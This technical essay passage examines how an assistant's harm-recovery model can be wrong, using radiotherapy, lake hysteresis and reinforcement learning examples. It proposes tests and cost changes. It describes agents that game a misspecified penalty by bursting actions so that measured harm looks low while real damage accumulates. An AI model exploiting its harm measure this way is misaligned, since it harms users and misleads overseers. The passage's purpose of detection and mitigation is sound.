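Hearing thresholds and Apple's allowances both recover, but neither measures the damage. The threshold mainly shows how well the sensory cells detect faint sounds. The allowance shows how many more records the software may send. A recovery model based on such a number can describe it perfectly and still say nothing about what remains. (Apple did not need to fit a curve to make this mistake, because it set the rate of renewal itself.)

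More data on the same signal would make a designer more confident but would not reveal permanent damage. In the four-step example, a designer who could measure h at every step would find that it halves during each step of rest, and would estimate ρ = 0.5 with no error. The measurements would be the same whether the permanent damage was zero or enormous.

An assistant's designer could easily choose a signal like this. Complaints are simple to count, but they may stop within an hour of a burst either because the user has calmed down or because they have decided that complaining is useless. People may also answer reminders again the next morning and still be closer to uninstalling the app. Habituation in the simulated activity app and step counts in HeartSteps, both described earlier, could mislead a designer in the same way.

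An agent that waits for the signal to recover also makes its own record look reassuring. In the four-step example, the harm stock is 0.533 just before the 20th burst, the same as before the first. But by then the permanent damage has reached 2.41, and the penalty for it at every step is larger than the steady schedule's entire penalty.

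## Slow repair, thresholds and hysteresis

A recovery model with a constant retention factor can be wrong even when harm heals completely. Recovery may be fast at first and much slower later, as it is after exhausting exercise, and above a certain level of harm it may stop altogether. In either case, an agent that acts again as soon as the modelled stock of harm has faded will act too soon.

### Two speeds of repair

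Suppose 90% of each unit of harm has ρ = 0.5, as the designer assumes, but the other 10% has ρ = 0.99, which gives it a half-life of 69 steps. After n steps of rest, the amount left from one unit is

0.9 · 0.5ⁿ + 0.1 · 0.99ⁿ

After seven steps this is 0.10, nearly all of it slow harm. The designer's model leaves less than 0.01.

The difference is modest for a single action but grows when the action is repeated. If the agent does one unit at every step, the fast part settles at 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and the slow part at 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, so the stock settles at 11.8, compared with 2 in the one-speed model.

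Resting for three steps in four barely helps. With a burst of four units every fourth step, the true stock cycles between about 14.0 and 10.3, but the designer's model estimates it at 0.533 just before each burst.

In the earlier example of four reminders sent together, the designer expected a net gain of 10 points. The designer's assumption about recovery was right for 90% of the harm, but with two-speed recovery each reminder eventually does 11.8 points of harm instead of 2. The burst is therefore 29.2 points worse than sending no reminders.

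A short trial would probably miss this, because the stock reaches only 3.6 after 20 steps of steady action and takes about 170 steps to pass 10. Measuring the first step of recovery more carefully doesn't help much either. One unit falls to 0.549 after one step, so a designer who fitted ρ to that step would predict a steady level of 2.2.

### Spinal cord injuries in CHART

Radiotherapists have had to deal with repair at several speeds. They usually divide the dose into many small treatments because healthy tissue repairs some of the damage between them. A conventional course lasts several weeks, which also gives surviving tumour cells time to multiply. Continuous hyperfractionated accelerated radiotherapy (CHART), devised at Mount Vernon Hospital in England, gives three treatments a day for 12 consecutive days.

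*Continuous, hyperfractionated, accelerated radiotherapy (CHART)* (Dische and Saunders, 1989) describes a pilot study that began in 1985. The first 38 patients received 1.4 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) per treatment, and the next 90 received 1.5 Gy, for totals of 50.4 and 54 Gy. The team left six hours between treatments on the same day because laboratory data indicated that a shorter interval would cut off the repair of healthy tissue. An interim assessment suggested that late damage might be lower than after conventional treatment.

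But four patients in the pilot studies developed myelopathy, an injury to the spinal cord. *Kinetics of repair in the spinal cord of the rat* (Landuyt, Fowler and colleagues, 1997) discusses whether slow repair could explain these cases. Several older rat studies had found a single repair half-time of 1 to 1.8 hours, which would leave between 2% and 10% of the repairable damage after six hours. In 1992, however, Ang and colleagues reported two speeds in rats, with 38% of the repair having a half-time of 0.7 hours and 62% a half-time of 3.8 hours. At those speeds, 21% of the repairable damage remains after six hours and 7% after twelve, so by the third treatment of the day, the damage left from the first two would equal 28% of the repairable damage from one treatment.

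Landuyt and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They gave rats two 2 Gy doses a day to the neck, with a gap of between half an hour and 24 hours, and added a single large dose at the end of the course. Then they worked out how much radiation, not counting the final dose, it took to paralyse half the rats. A higher figure means that more repair took place between doses:

| Gap between the two daily doses | Dose that paralysed half the rats |
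|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 46.7 Gy |
| 1 hour | 54.0 Gy |
| 2 hours | 52.2 Gy |
| 4 hours | 52.2 Gy |
| 8 hours | 56.5 Gy |
| 24 hours | 61.2 Gy |

The standard statistical analysis gave a single repair half-time of about 15 minutes, and adding a second speed did not improve the fit. But repair that fast would have finished within two hours, and the rats clearly tolerated more radiation with a 24-hour gap than with a four-hour one. Landuyt and colleagues therefore preferred to explain the results with two speeds of repair. They used a graph to estimate the slow half-time at roughly 6.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 13 hours. They had no measurements between 8 and 24 hours, when slow repair would have been easiest to see.

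Slow repair is a plausible but unproven cause of the four injuries. Landuyt and colleagues note that the 3.8-hour half-time found by Ang's group is slightly too short to explain them easily, unless people repair more slowly than rats. *Impact of time-related factors on biologically accurate radiotherapy treatment planning* still describes the half-time for the spinal cord as uncertain, and cites a rat estimate of 5.0 hours with a confidence interval of 0.6 to 9.3 hours.

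The doctors restricted the dose without waiting for an answer. *The CHART Regimen and Morbidity* (2009) reports that late reactions in the nervous system led to a limit of 40 Gy. The randomized trials kept the minimum gap of six hours but applied this limit to the spinal cord, with 44 Gy as an absolute maximum. For comparison, *Radiation dose-volume effects in the spinal cord* (2010) estimates the risk of myelopathy at under 1% for 54 Gy in conventional treatments of 1.8–2 Gy. *Randomised multicentre trials of CHART vs conventional radiotherapy in head and neck* (Saunders, Dische and colleagues, 1996) gave interim results for 1,481 patients, with no established case of radiation myelitis in either trial. The shorter course also improved survival in lung cancer, with 30% of patients alive after two years, compared with 20% after conventional treatment.

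### More than two speeds

The repair half-time a researcher finds depends on the gaps they test. In *A Comment on Qi et al*, Fowler (2012) points out that short gaps reveal only fast repair and long gaps only slow repair. His example is *Repair halftimes estimated from observations of treatment-related morbidity after CHART or conventional* (Bentzen, 1999), which found no half-time below about four hours in data from CHART patients, whose shortest gap was six hours. Fowler also suspects that dividing repair into two speeds is an oversimplification.

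Repair that seems to have finished can also resume much later. Landuyt and colleagues found no further repair in rats between one day and 50 days. But the 2010 review of spinal cord doses describes partial repair in animals and people that becomes evident about six months after treatment and increases over the next two years. *Risk of Myelopathy Following Second Local Treatment after Initial Irradiation of Spine* cites recovery of about 10% if the second course comes within 14 months and about 25% if it comes later. A designer who saw only the 50-day plateau could mistake very slow repair for permanent damage.

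Fowler's earlier paper, *Repair between Dose Fractions*, proposed a one-parameter curve in which repair slows continuously. The remaining damage falls from 1 to 1/2 in the first interval, then to 1/3, then to 1/4. After seven intervals, 12.5% remains, compared with 0.8% if it had halved each time.

This curve could mean two different things for an agent that acts repeatedly. If each unit of harm fades according to its own age, the stock under steady action is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit (it is 5.2 after 100 steps and 7.5 after 1,000). The same curve also results if the speed of recovery is proportional to the square of the total stock. The recovery function R is then convex, so the stock settles under steady action, and bursts lower its average. A designer cannot tell which of these is true by watching a single recovery.

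### Lakes that stay green

In all these examples, rest reduces the harm, even if slowly. Shallow lakes show how recovery can go into reverse.

Fertilizer and waste water bring phosphorus into a lake, where it feeds algae. The algae make the water cloudy, so plants on the bottom lose their light and disappear. The water fleas that eat algae disappear with the plants, so the algae grow even more. These changes make it hard to restore a green lake by reducing the pollution. Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues note in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes* that a lake often returns to its clear state only at a lower phosphorus inflow than the one that turned it green. This is hysteresis, in which the state of a system depends on its history as well as on current conditions.

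Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use a simple model from the work of ecologists such as Carpenter and Scheffer:

dx/dt = a − b·x + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the algae, so it corresponds to the harm stock, not the agent's action. The inflow is a, and the rate of removal is b. The last term is phosphorus that the lake recycles internally, which rises steeply at moderate pollution and then levels off.

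With no inflow, pollution falls at a rate, as a share of x, of b − x/(1 + x²). If recovery followed a constant ρ, this rate would be the same at every level of pollution. Instead, it varies enormously:

| Pollution x | Rate of fall, b = 0.48 | Rate of fall, b = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | −0.8% (rises) | 3.2% |
| 1.0 | −2% (rises) | 2% |
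| 1.5 | 1.8% | 5.8% |

At b = 0.48, recycling balances removal at x = 0.75 and x = 1.33. The lower value is a critical threshold. If a burst lifts pollution to 0.7, the pollution fades to zero, but if it lifts pollution to 0.8, the pollution slowly rises to 1.33 and stays there, even if no more phosphorus enters the lake.

At b = 0.52, rest always restores the lake, but recovery almost stalls around x = 1. Pollution takes about 31 units of time to fall from 1.5 to 0.5, then only about 5 to fall by two-thirds again, to about 0.17. Without recycling, each fall would take about 2 units.

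Mäler and colleagues show that when b is 0.5 or less, reducing inflow alone cannot rescue a lake that has turned green, although changing b might, for example by releasing certain fish. When b is between 0.5 and about 0.65, the lake has hysteresis but can recover, and above that range there is no hysteresis. They also report that parameter estimates differ considerably between lakes. A designer with data only from low pollution would see fast recovery whether b was 0.48 or 0.52, and would need to know b quite precisely to tell whether a large burst was safe.

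Other systems switch between two recovery rates. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) models a resource, such as a fish population, whose growth rate drops when the population falls below a critical size and recovers only when the population passes a larger one. If the population starts in the healthy range, the best plan is the same with or without hysteresis. A planner that knows the dynamics therefore loses nothing to hysteresis from that starting point, but a planner with the wrong model could.

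### Why bursts are riskier near a threshold

Two schedules with the same average inflow can leave a lake in very different states. At b = 0.48, a steady inflow of 0.04 keeps pollution at about 0.11. If the same average arrives in bursts, 0.8 is added every 20 units of time, and the first burst takes a clean lake past the threshold of 0.75.

Several bursts of pollution may together turn a lake green even if it could recover from any one of them. Mäler and colleagues use b = 0.6 for most of their analysis. With that value, a clear lake turns green if the steady inflow exceeds 0.1021, and turns clear again only when the inflow falls to about 0.09. At an inflow of 0.1, pollution settles at 1/3 if it starts below 1/2, and at 1 if it starts above. This inflow is also close to the one they find optimal when they give enough weight to keeping the lake clear, so even an optimally managed lake is close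 to the inflow that would turn it green.

Suppose an agent takes over a lake with pollution at 1/3 and replaces the steady inflow of 0.1 with bursts of 0.4 every four units of time. The first burst lifts pollution to 0.73, and it falls almost to its starting level, to 0.34, before the next. After ten bursts, however, pollution just before the next one is about 0.53, and eventually it cycles between 0.78 and 1.18. Average pollution is then nearly three times what it was under the steady schedule.

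The cause is the shape of the recovery function, R(x) = b·x − x²/(1 + x²). When the lake is clear, it can remove phosphorus at a maximum rate of 0.1021, reached at x = 0.41. A steady inflow of 0.1 needs almost all of that capacity. Bursts push pollution above the range around x = 0.41 and rests let it drop below. Removal is slower at those levels, so the lake removes less than it receives.

If the agent now goes back to the steady schedule, pollution settles at 1 instead of 1/3, because it is already above 1/2. To return to 1/3, the agent would have to reduce the inflow below its original level for a while. A recovery model with a constant ρ has only one steady level for each inflow, so a planner using it would expect the old schedule to return the lake to its earlier state.

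### When steady pressure does more damage

Bursts can lead to lower average pollution than a steady inflow of the same total amount. With b = 0.6, a steady inflow of 0.105 is slightly more than the lake can take and stay clear, and pollution settles at about 1.05. Bursts of 2.1 every 20 units of time have the same average inflow, but the lake has time to recover between them. Pollution jumps to 2.11 after each burst, falls almost to zero before the next, and averages 0.67.

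These bursts cross the dangerous range, and the lake recovers each time only because b is above 0.5. At b = 0.48, it would not recover from the first burst. No schedule with this average can keep the lake in its clear range all the time, because the lake can remove at most 0.1021 there.

Bursts can stay below a threshold that steady action crosses only if rest allows a kind of recovery that steady action prevents. Suppose irritation halves during each silent step but does not fade during a step with an interruption. If the assistant interrupts once at every step, irritation grows by 1 each time and passes a threshold of 5 at the sixth step. If it interrupts four times in one step and then rests for three, irritation never exceeds about 4.57. The developer who needs an uninterrupted half hour to get back into an architecture problem may be in roughly this position.

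CHART may have had this effect on skin. Saunders and colleagues expected the compressed course to cause a more severe skin reaction, but the reaction was milder than after conventional treatment and healed quickly. They suggest that CHART was over before the skin began to regrow, so radiation did not interfere with the regrowth. A conventional course continues for weeks after that point. The comparison is confounded because CHART patients with head and neck cancer also received a lower total dose, 54 Gy instead of 66 Gy.

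In the lining of the mouth and throat, by contrast, reactions were more severe under CHART, although they began and subsided sooner. In the lung cancer trial, 49% of CHART patients had moderate or severe difficulty swallowing, compared with 19% after conventional treatment. A designer who combined both tissues into one harm stock could not give a single answer on whether the burst was better.

### Recovery that wears out

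Each burst may also leave the system less able to recover from the next. In the four-step example, suppose the true ρ starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.01 with every burst. After 40 bursts it is 0.9, and if it stayed there, the average harm stock would approach 10 instead of 2. The software still uses ρ = 0.5, so the capped charge remains at 1.4 per step.

A lake could deteriorate like this if phosphorus collects in the sediment. *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) describes a fuller version of the model with a separate equation for phosphorus in the sediment. In the simple version, b equals s·m/r, where s is the rate of loss, m is a constant and r is the maximum rate of recycling. If phosphorus in the sediment raises r, b falls.

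For example, suppose b starts at 0.6, each burst of 0.8 lowers it by 0.005, and bursts come 40 units of time apart. Pollution takes 8 units of time to fall from 0.8 to 0.1 after the first burst, 11 after the 11th, and 32 after the 22nd. All 22 times, the lake is almost clean before the next burst. The 23rd burst pushes the lake past the threshold, and it never recovers. Recovery slows only slightly over the first half of the sequence, so a designer who checked the first ten cycles would see little cause for concern.

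A steady schedule also turns the clear lake green if the wear depends on the total amount of phosphorus. With the same average inflow, 0.02, and the same wear per unit, this happens only after the lake has received about 64 bursts' worth. If only high peaks caused wear, the steady schedule would cause none.

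## Testing whether recovery is real

If an assistant always rests for the same length of time, its data can test its recovery model only at that rest length, even if it runs every day and produces plenty of data.

Suppose an assistant sends a burst, rests for three steps and repeats, and the designer measures the user's irritation just before each new burst. After the first burst, 12.5% of the irritation remains, as ρ = 0.5 predicts. The reading would be the same if 87.5% of the irritation vanished in the first step and the rest were permanent. Readings before later bursts would distinguish these two explanations, because permanent irritation builds up. But the readings only cover irritation that is 3, 7, 11 and so on steps old. The designer can't tell from them how much is left after one step, and would need to know this if the assistant started taking shorter rests.

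The agent also rests for three steps because that is long enough under its recovery model, so a wrong model affects which data the designer gets.

### How a wrong model can survive its own data

*Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) describes a controller with two inputs that initially estimates that the second has no effect. It therefore never uses the second input, so its estimate stays at zero. An agent that initially estimates that longer rests bring no benefit is in a similar position.

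An agent's errors can also persist while it keeps learning from varied data, if its model has the wrong form. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) describes an investor who assumes that shocks to her needs and to productivity are independent, although they tend to rise together. She invests more when productivity is low, so she underestimates productivity and keeps investing too little.

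Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, study when a policy π and a model with parameter θ sustain each other in this way. The policy must be optimal under the model, and the model must minimize

D(θ | π) = Σ μ(s) · π(a | s) · KL(s, a)

Here μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, and KL(s, a) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the truth. If the agent never takes an action in some state, errors about that action there have no weight. Zhu and Han prove that at least one such pair exists under fairly mild conditions. If the true model is among the candidates, the pair can consist of that model and the best policy, so the result does not mean that every agent gets stuck with a harmful error.

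The best-fitting ρ can depend on the schedule that produced the data. In the two-speed example, where a tenth of the harm has a half-life of 69 steps, a designer who fits ρ to the first step after a single burst gets 0.55, and one who fits it to the first seven steps gets 0.72. If the agent has already done one unit every eighth step for a very long time, fitting ρ to the seven steps after its latest burst gives 0.92.

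Engineers deal with this problem by adding variation that the controller would not produce on its own. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) adds a random signal to a system under feedback to make its input informative. *Regret Analysis of Certainty Equivalence Policies in Continuous-Time Linear-Quadratic Systems* (2022) explains that recording actions adds little information when they are almost a fixed function of the state. It proposes a controller that randomizes its parameter estimates. For an agent that rests, the designer can randomize the length of each rest. Randomizing each message separately, as in the HeartSteps pilot, is less effective because it rarely produces long breaks.

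### Varying the rest length

If ρ is constant, every rest length should give the same estimate of it. With two speeds of recovery, the estimate rises with the length of the rest:

| Steps of rest after one unit | Harm left, ρ = 0.5 | Harm left, two speeds | ρ estimated from the two-speed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.549 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.323 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.152 | 0.62 |
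| 8 | 0.004 | 0.096 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.085 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.92 |

The two predictions differ most after six steps, by 0.093. Longer rests mainly help distinguish slowly fading harm from permanent damage. If the slowly fading tenth were permanent, 0.1 would remain after 32 steps instead of 0.072.

The designer should draw the rest lengths at random in advance. If the assistant takes its long rests whenever the user is in meetings, the readings will mix the effect of resting with the effect of meetings. Burst sizes should vary too, because the harm from small bursts may fade completely while larger bursts cross a threshold beyond which it does not. If the measurement does not register some kind of damage, changing the rest lengths will not reveal it.

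### Equal averages with different peaks

A designer can also compare two schedules with the same average amount of harmful action, such as one unit every step and four units every fourth step. If each unit of harm fades independently of the others, both schedules produce the same average harm stock, which is 2 with ρ = 0.5 and 11.8 with two speeds.

A difference in the averages is therefore evidence that recovery depends on the level of harm or on the schedule. If bursts produce more harm, they may be crossing a threshold. If they produce less, severe harm may fade especially fast, or steady action may be preventing recovery. In the lake with b = 0.6, replacing a steady inflow of 0.1 with bursts almost triples the average pollution in the long run, which a long enough test would detect.

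The test does not detect a wrong ρ or a slow component, because these affect both averages equally. The designer also has to measure harm throughout the cycle. In the four-step example, the stock just before a burst is 0.533, compared with 2 under the steady schedule, so measuring only then would make bursts look almost four times better.

Testing the schedules on separate groups of users is safer than switching one group between them. If bursts push a group past a threshold, it may stay there after the switch to the steady schedule, and testers would then blame the steady schedule for harm the bursts caused. The average load also matters, because schedules that look equal at a low load may differ at the load the agent will use.

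### Drift before each burst

Harm that heals slowly is hard to see after one burst but builds up over many. Suppose an agent does one unit of harm every eight steps, and the designer takes a reading seven steps after each burst, just before the next one. With the two-speed numbers, the harm remaining after N bursts is

Σ [0.9 · 0.5⁷⁺⁸ᵏ + 0.1 · 0.99⁷⁺⁸ᵏ], for k from 0 to N − 1

Each value of k stands for one earlier burst. After a single burst the residue is 0.10, while the one-speed model predicts 0.008. If each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the designer would need about 19 single-burst trials for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Each trial would have to start after a full recovery, which takes hundreds of steps.

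Repeated bursts make the difference much easier to see:

| Reading just before | One speed, ρ = 0.5 | Two speeds | Slow tenth permanent instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd burst | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 6th burst | 0.008 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 11th burst | 0.008 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| 21st burst | 0.008 | 0.97 | 2.01 |
| 101st burst | 0.008 | 1.21 | 10.01 |

The residue grows from twice the standard deviation of the noise at the sixth burst to almost five times at the twenty-first, when slow harm accounts for 0.965 of the 0.97. In the table, slow harm levels off while permanent damage keeps growing. The two are hard to tell apart at the sixth burst, when they differ by 0.10, but not at the twenty-first.

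The baseline can rise even when the model is right. If the true ρ is 0.95, the residue before each burst rises until it levels off at 2.07, as a designer who assumed that value would expect. The designer should therefore compare the readings with the model's predictions, and with a group that receives no bursts in case irritation is rising for some other reason.

Drift can also go unnoticed. If the most irritated users uninstall the assistant, the average irritation among those who remain may stay flat. Similarly, the lake that gradually loses its ability to recover shows almost no drift before it turns green.

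### Raising and lowering the load slowly

A designer can test for hysteresis by raising the load in small steps, waiting at each step until the harm settles, and then lowering the load in the same way. In the lake with b = 0.6, pollution at an inflow of 0.095 settles at 0.28 on the way up but at 0.94 on the way down, once the lake has turned green. On a graph of pollution against inflow, the two paths form a loop.

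Slow recovery can produce a similar loop if the designer changes the load too quickly. Suppose harm with two speeds starts at zero, and the load is one unit per step, then two, then one again, for 20 steps each. The stock is 3.6 at the end of the first period and 7.8 at the end of the last, although the load is the same. This is not hysteresis, because the stock would eventually settle at 11.8 in both cases if the load stayed at one. Holding each load for longer shrinks this loop, while a loop caused by hysteresis remains. But with a half-life of 69 steps, each load might have to last several hundred steps.

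The test raises the load slowly, so it may not show what a sudden burst would do to a lake like the one with b = 0.48. It also produces a loop only if the load crosses the threshold, and that lake would then stay green.

### Measuring the harm a second way

All of these tests fail if the measurement misses the damage. Hearing tests alone would not have revealed the lost synapses in the mouse experiments. For an assistant, a second signal could be how many people turn off notifications over the following month, or a survey run by a team that does not work on the assistant.

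The second signal should not share the weaknesses of the first. Two scores calculated from the same complaints, for example, could both fall while users were still angry. A similar problem arises when a learned model evaluates an agent. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the evaluation's value depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. The designer should also leave the second signal out of the agent's reward, or the agent could learn to influence it.

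A second signal may still miss the damage or detect it too late. A count of the mice's nerve cells at two weeks would have looked close to normal.

Surveys also burden the people who answer them, and one survey may not be enough. Gao and colleagues note that an agent may need to keep measuring a user's hidden state even if it already knows how that state evolves, because random events keep changing it. A successful test of the recovery model therefore does not show that a particular user has recovered today.

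### Estimating recovery from a single run

If an agent receives the harm measurements as rewards, it can estimate ρ itself. Liu and colleagues, whose listener tires of a song, give a method that uses the same option many times in a row. It records how far each reward falls below the first, and calls this loss y. If satiation follows their equation, then

y(j+1) = ρ · y(j) + λρ + noise

where λ is the strength of the satiation effect. In the earlier example, the rewards were 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so the losses are 0, 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625. Each loss is half the previous one plus 1.5. A least-squares regression therefore gives a slope of ρ = 0.5, and dividing the 1.5 by the slope gives λ = 3. With noise, the error in both estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

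The run contains no rests, so the method predicts recovery during rest by assuming that an effect shrinks to ρⁿ of its size after n steps. This requires linear, time-invariant dynamics, meaning that the effects of earlier uses add up and ρ is the same at every satiation level, at every time, and during both use and rest. The simulations by Liu and colleagues have these dynamics, so they test how well the method estimates ρ but not whether people recover this way.

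If recovery happens at two speeds, the method can badly misjudge how much of the effect remains after a long rest. A noise-free run of eleven uses gives an estimated ρ of about 0.74. A model with this ρ predicts that almost none of the effect of one use remains after 32 steps of rest, but 7% actually does.

Including rests of different lengths would help reveal this error, but it makes the simple regression invalid. Liu and colleagues explain that when the rests vary in length, the observations no longer come from one equation with fixed parameters. They suggest maximum likelihood estimation as a practical alternative, but say it is difficult to prove how much data it would need.

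The regression is still valid if every gap is m steps long, but it estimates ρᵐ instead of ρ. The paper's proof shows that converting this estimate back to ρ can multiply the error by up to 1/ρᵐ⁻¹. For ρ = 0.5 and gaps of eight steps, the factor can be as large as 128, because so little satiation is left to measure.

### Testing without causing the damage

Some of these tests can cause the harm they are meant to detect. Short rests may leave users angry, and slowly raising the load may push them past a threshold.

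Simulation avoids this. *reBandit* (2024) presents an algorithm that sends messages to help people reduce their cannabis use. In its simulations, repeated messages made either half or all of the users less responsive, and the effect was either weak or strong. A designer could vary recovery in a similar way, for example by planning with ρ = 0.5 and then testing the plan on simulated users who recover at two speeds. This would show which errors the agent would exploit, but not how real users recover.

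Simulations can also make the problem easier than it is. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) sampled 100 synthetic patients from models fitted to data from a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes each participant's treatment many times. The algorithms in the simulation had full access to a quantity that the researchers had to infer from the trial data. If a simulated user's irritation is visible in this way, slow recovery will be much easier to detect than in real people.

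Historical data are most useful if past rests varied for reasons unrelated to the users' mood, as in a randomized trial or a server outage. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) proposes a model for records of the messages people received each day and how active they were. Such records can show whether messages become effective again after a break, but people may respond to a message and still resent it.

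If a designer has to test on real users, small bursts are safer, but their effects are harder to measure. In the drift example, bursts a tenth of the size leave a residue of 0.097 before the twenty-first burst, about half the standard deviation of the noise. Small bursts also can't reveal a threshold above their own peak.

The designer can increase the size gradually and watch for slower recovery. In the lake with b = 0.48, recovery slows sharply before pollution reaches the threshold, so the designer could stop in time.

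### Changing the agent's retention factor

The tests so far examine the user's recovery. The designer can also test whether an agent's bursts depend on the recovery model by changing ρ in the model and checking whether the bursts change.

This follows an idea from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse goes right because the cheese has a 90% chance of being there. If the chance falls to 10% and the mouse learns of the change, it goes left. Most policies learned by reinforcement learning stay fixed after training and cannot adapt like this, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent.

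A planner therefore has to replan with the new ρ, and a learning system has to retrain. In the satiation example, where uses are best spaced evenly, the best gap is two steps for ρ = 0.5, six for ρ = 0.8 and thirteen for ρ = 0.9. If the agent's timing changes in roughly this way while everything else stays the same, the timing depends on the assumed rate of recovery.

Changing the score without retraining the policy can give a different result from changing it and retraining. A policy that acts whenever the displayed score falls below 0.6 will wait longer if the score fades more slowly. A policy that has learned to rest for three steps will still rest for three steps, although retraining with the new ρ might change that.

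The designer should record how much harmful action the agent takes as well as when. Under a linear charge, timing doesn't affect the long-run total, so a new ρ may change whether acting is worthwhile without changing when the agent acts. In the example of four reminders, a planner choosing between sending them all together and sending none would stop sending them if ρ rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Learning systems also vary by chance, as the simulated careers showed, so the designer should train several agents with each value of ρ.

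If the bursts change, they depend on the assumption, but the assumption may still be true. An agent with an accurate model should also change its plans when someone changes ρ, and the experiment doesn't measure how users recover. To show model exploitation, the designer still has to compare the bursts with the best steady schedule under the true dynamics. If the bursts don't change, something else may be causing them, such as a deadline or a fixed penalty for each action, and correcting ρ may not remove them.

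### Recent methods for learned models

Researchers have developed several ways to find errors in world models, which are learned models that predict the effects of an agent's actions. Some of the methods here could be adapted for recovery models, though none were designed for them.

The simplest test is to compare the return an agent expects with the return it gets. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does this for a simulated swing-up task, using three training seeds and ten test episodes for each. The differences were small, which suggests, according to the paper, that the policy may not be exploiting its model. If an agent is penalized for annoying users, the actual return would have to include their measured annoyance. If the designer calculates both returns with the same ρ, the two can match even when users are very annoyed.

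*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) keeps the world model running after training and compares its predictions for the next few steps with what happens. In the drift example, this would give little warning at first, because one step after the first burst the model predicts 0.5 and the true value is 0.549. The gap is much larger in the last step before the twenty-first burst, when the model predicts a fall from 0.99 to 0.49 but the true value falls only to 0.97. Like the comparison of returns, this check requires measuring the harm itself.

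*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) looks for places where several learned models disagree, then corrects the errors there using judgements about which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 judgements, made by a program rather than by people, raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the method did not target disagreement.

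RENEW targets obvious errors, such as an agent passing through a wall. A person comparing two imagined sequences probably could not tell whether irritation would more realistically halve in one hour or in three. Disagreement between models may not help either if every model assumes a constant ρ and is trained on the same three-step rests, because they can all make the same wrong prediction. It would be more useful to compare different kinds of model, such as one with a single recovery speed, one with two and one with permanent damage, and to test the rest lengths at which their predictions differ most.

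If the agent is a language model, its written reasoning may also provide evidence. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example from a text game in which the world model generates a message that the player cannot dance in a closet but awards ten points anyway. The agent writes that amusing actions earn points, then tries singing. A designer could search the agent's reasoning for remarks about waiting for the annoyance score to drop. Finding no such remarks would prove little, because an agent can learn when to act without writing down why.

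## Changing the cost so that damaging bursts do not pay

The designer can correct ρ if tests show it is wrong, but the agent may still have a reason to burst. In the four-step example, ρ = 0.5 is correct for the irritation, yet the bursting assistant's capped charge is still 1.4 per step, compared with 2 for the steady one. Each burst also raises the stock to 4.267, above 3, where permanent damage begins. The designer therefore has to change the charge, add a limit, or do both.

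### Limiting the peak

The most direct remedy is a peak limit, which forbids any action that would raise the stock above 3. The software has access to its own h, so it can block any action larger than 3 − 0.5·h(t−1).

A burst every fourth step can then be at most 2.81 units, or an average of 0.70 units per step, because the stock just after the burst satisfies H = H/16 + 2.81 = 3. Steady action can average 1.5 units per step, more than twice as much, because the stock then settles at the limit of 3. If the reward is proportional to the amount of action and acting is worthwhile at all, steady action at 1.5 is the best schedule under the limit, even with the capped charge.

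Bursts can still lower the capped charge if something else holds the average at one unit per step. Two units every second step bring a charge of 1.67 instead of 2. Long stretches at the limit followed by long rests bring it close to 1.33, and no schedule within the limit goes lower. None of these schedules does permanent damage, so the remaining saving is much less worrying.

The limit also forbids bursts that would be good for the user. In the earlier example of four reminders, sending them together is the best schedule for someone who recovers at ρ = 0.5, but it raises the stock to 4.27.

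A peak limit also depends on the recovery model, because it restricts the modelled stock rather than the true stock. If the true ρ is 0.8, steady action at 1.5 units per step raises the true stock to 7.5, while the largest permitted burst every fourth step raises it to 4.76. If the true stock determines the damage, the steady schedule does about seven times as much permanent damage per step as the bursts.

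Peak limits are harder to enforce when the agent cannot predict the effect of its actions exactly. Learning algorithms often turn a limit into a penalty and raise the penalty rate until the agent complies. In an ordinary CMDP, under standard conditions, the right rate leads to the same score as imposing the limit directly, a property called strong duality. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that strong duality can fail for peak limits, even with only two states. It proposes a substitute problem whose solution exceeds the limit by at most a small chosen amount, and reports that the method stayed within the limit in experiments with altered dynamics.

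### Charging more for high levels

Another remedy is to change the shape of the penalty function. A linear penalty removes the advantage of acting in bursts but does not discourage damage. A quadratic penalty is higher for bursts (6.04 per step) than for steady action (4 per step).

The quadratic charge is too high for harms that level off. Suppose a furious user cannot get much angrier and there is no permanent damage, so the capped charge describes the harm correctly. If the designer halves the quadratic charge, steady action is charged the correct 2, but the burst is charged 3.02, more than twice its true harm of 1.4. The agent then chooses the steady schedule, which does 43% more harm than the burst.

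A charge can instead rise steeply only where the damage begins. The designer keeps the existing charge and adds

k · max(0, h − 3)

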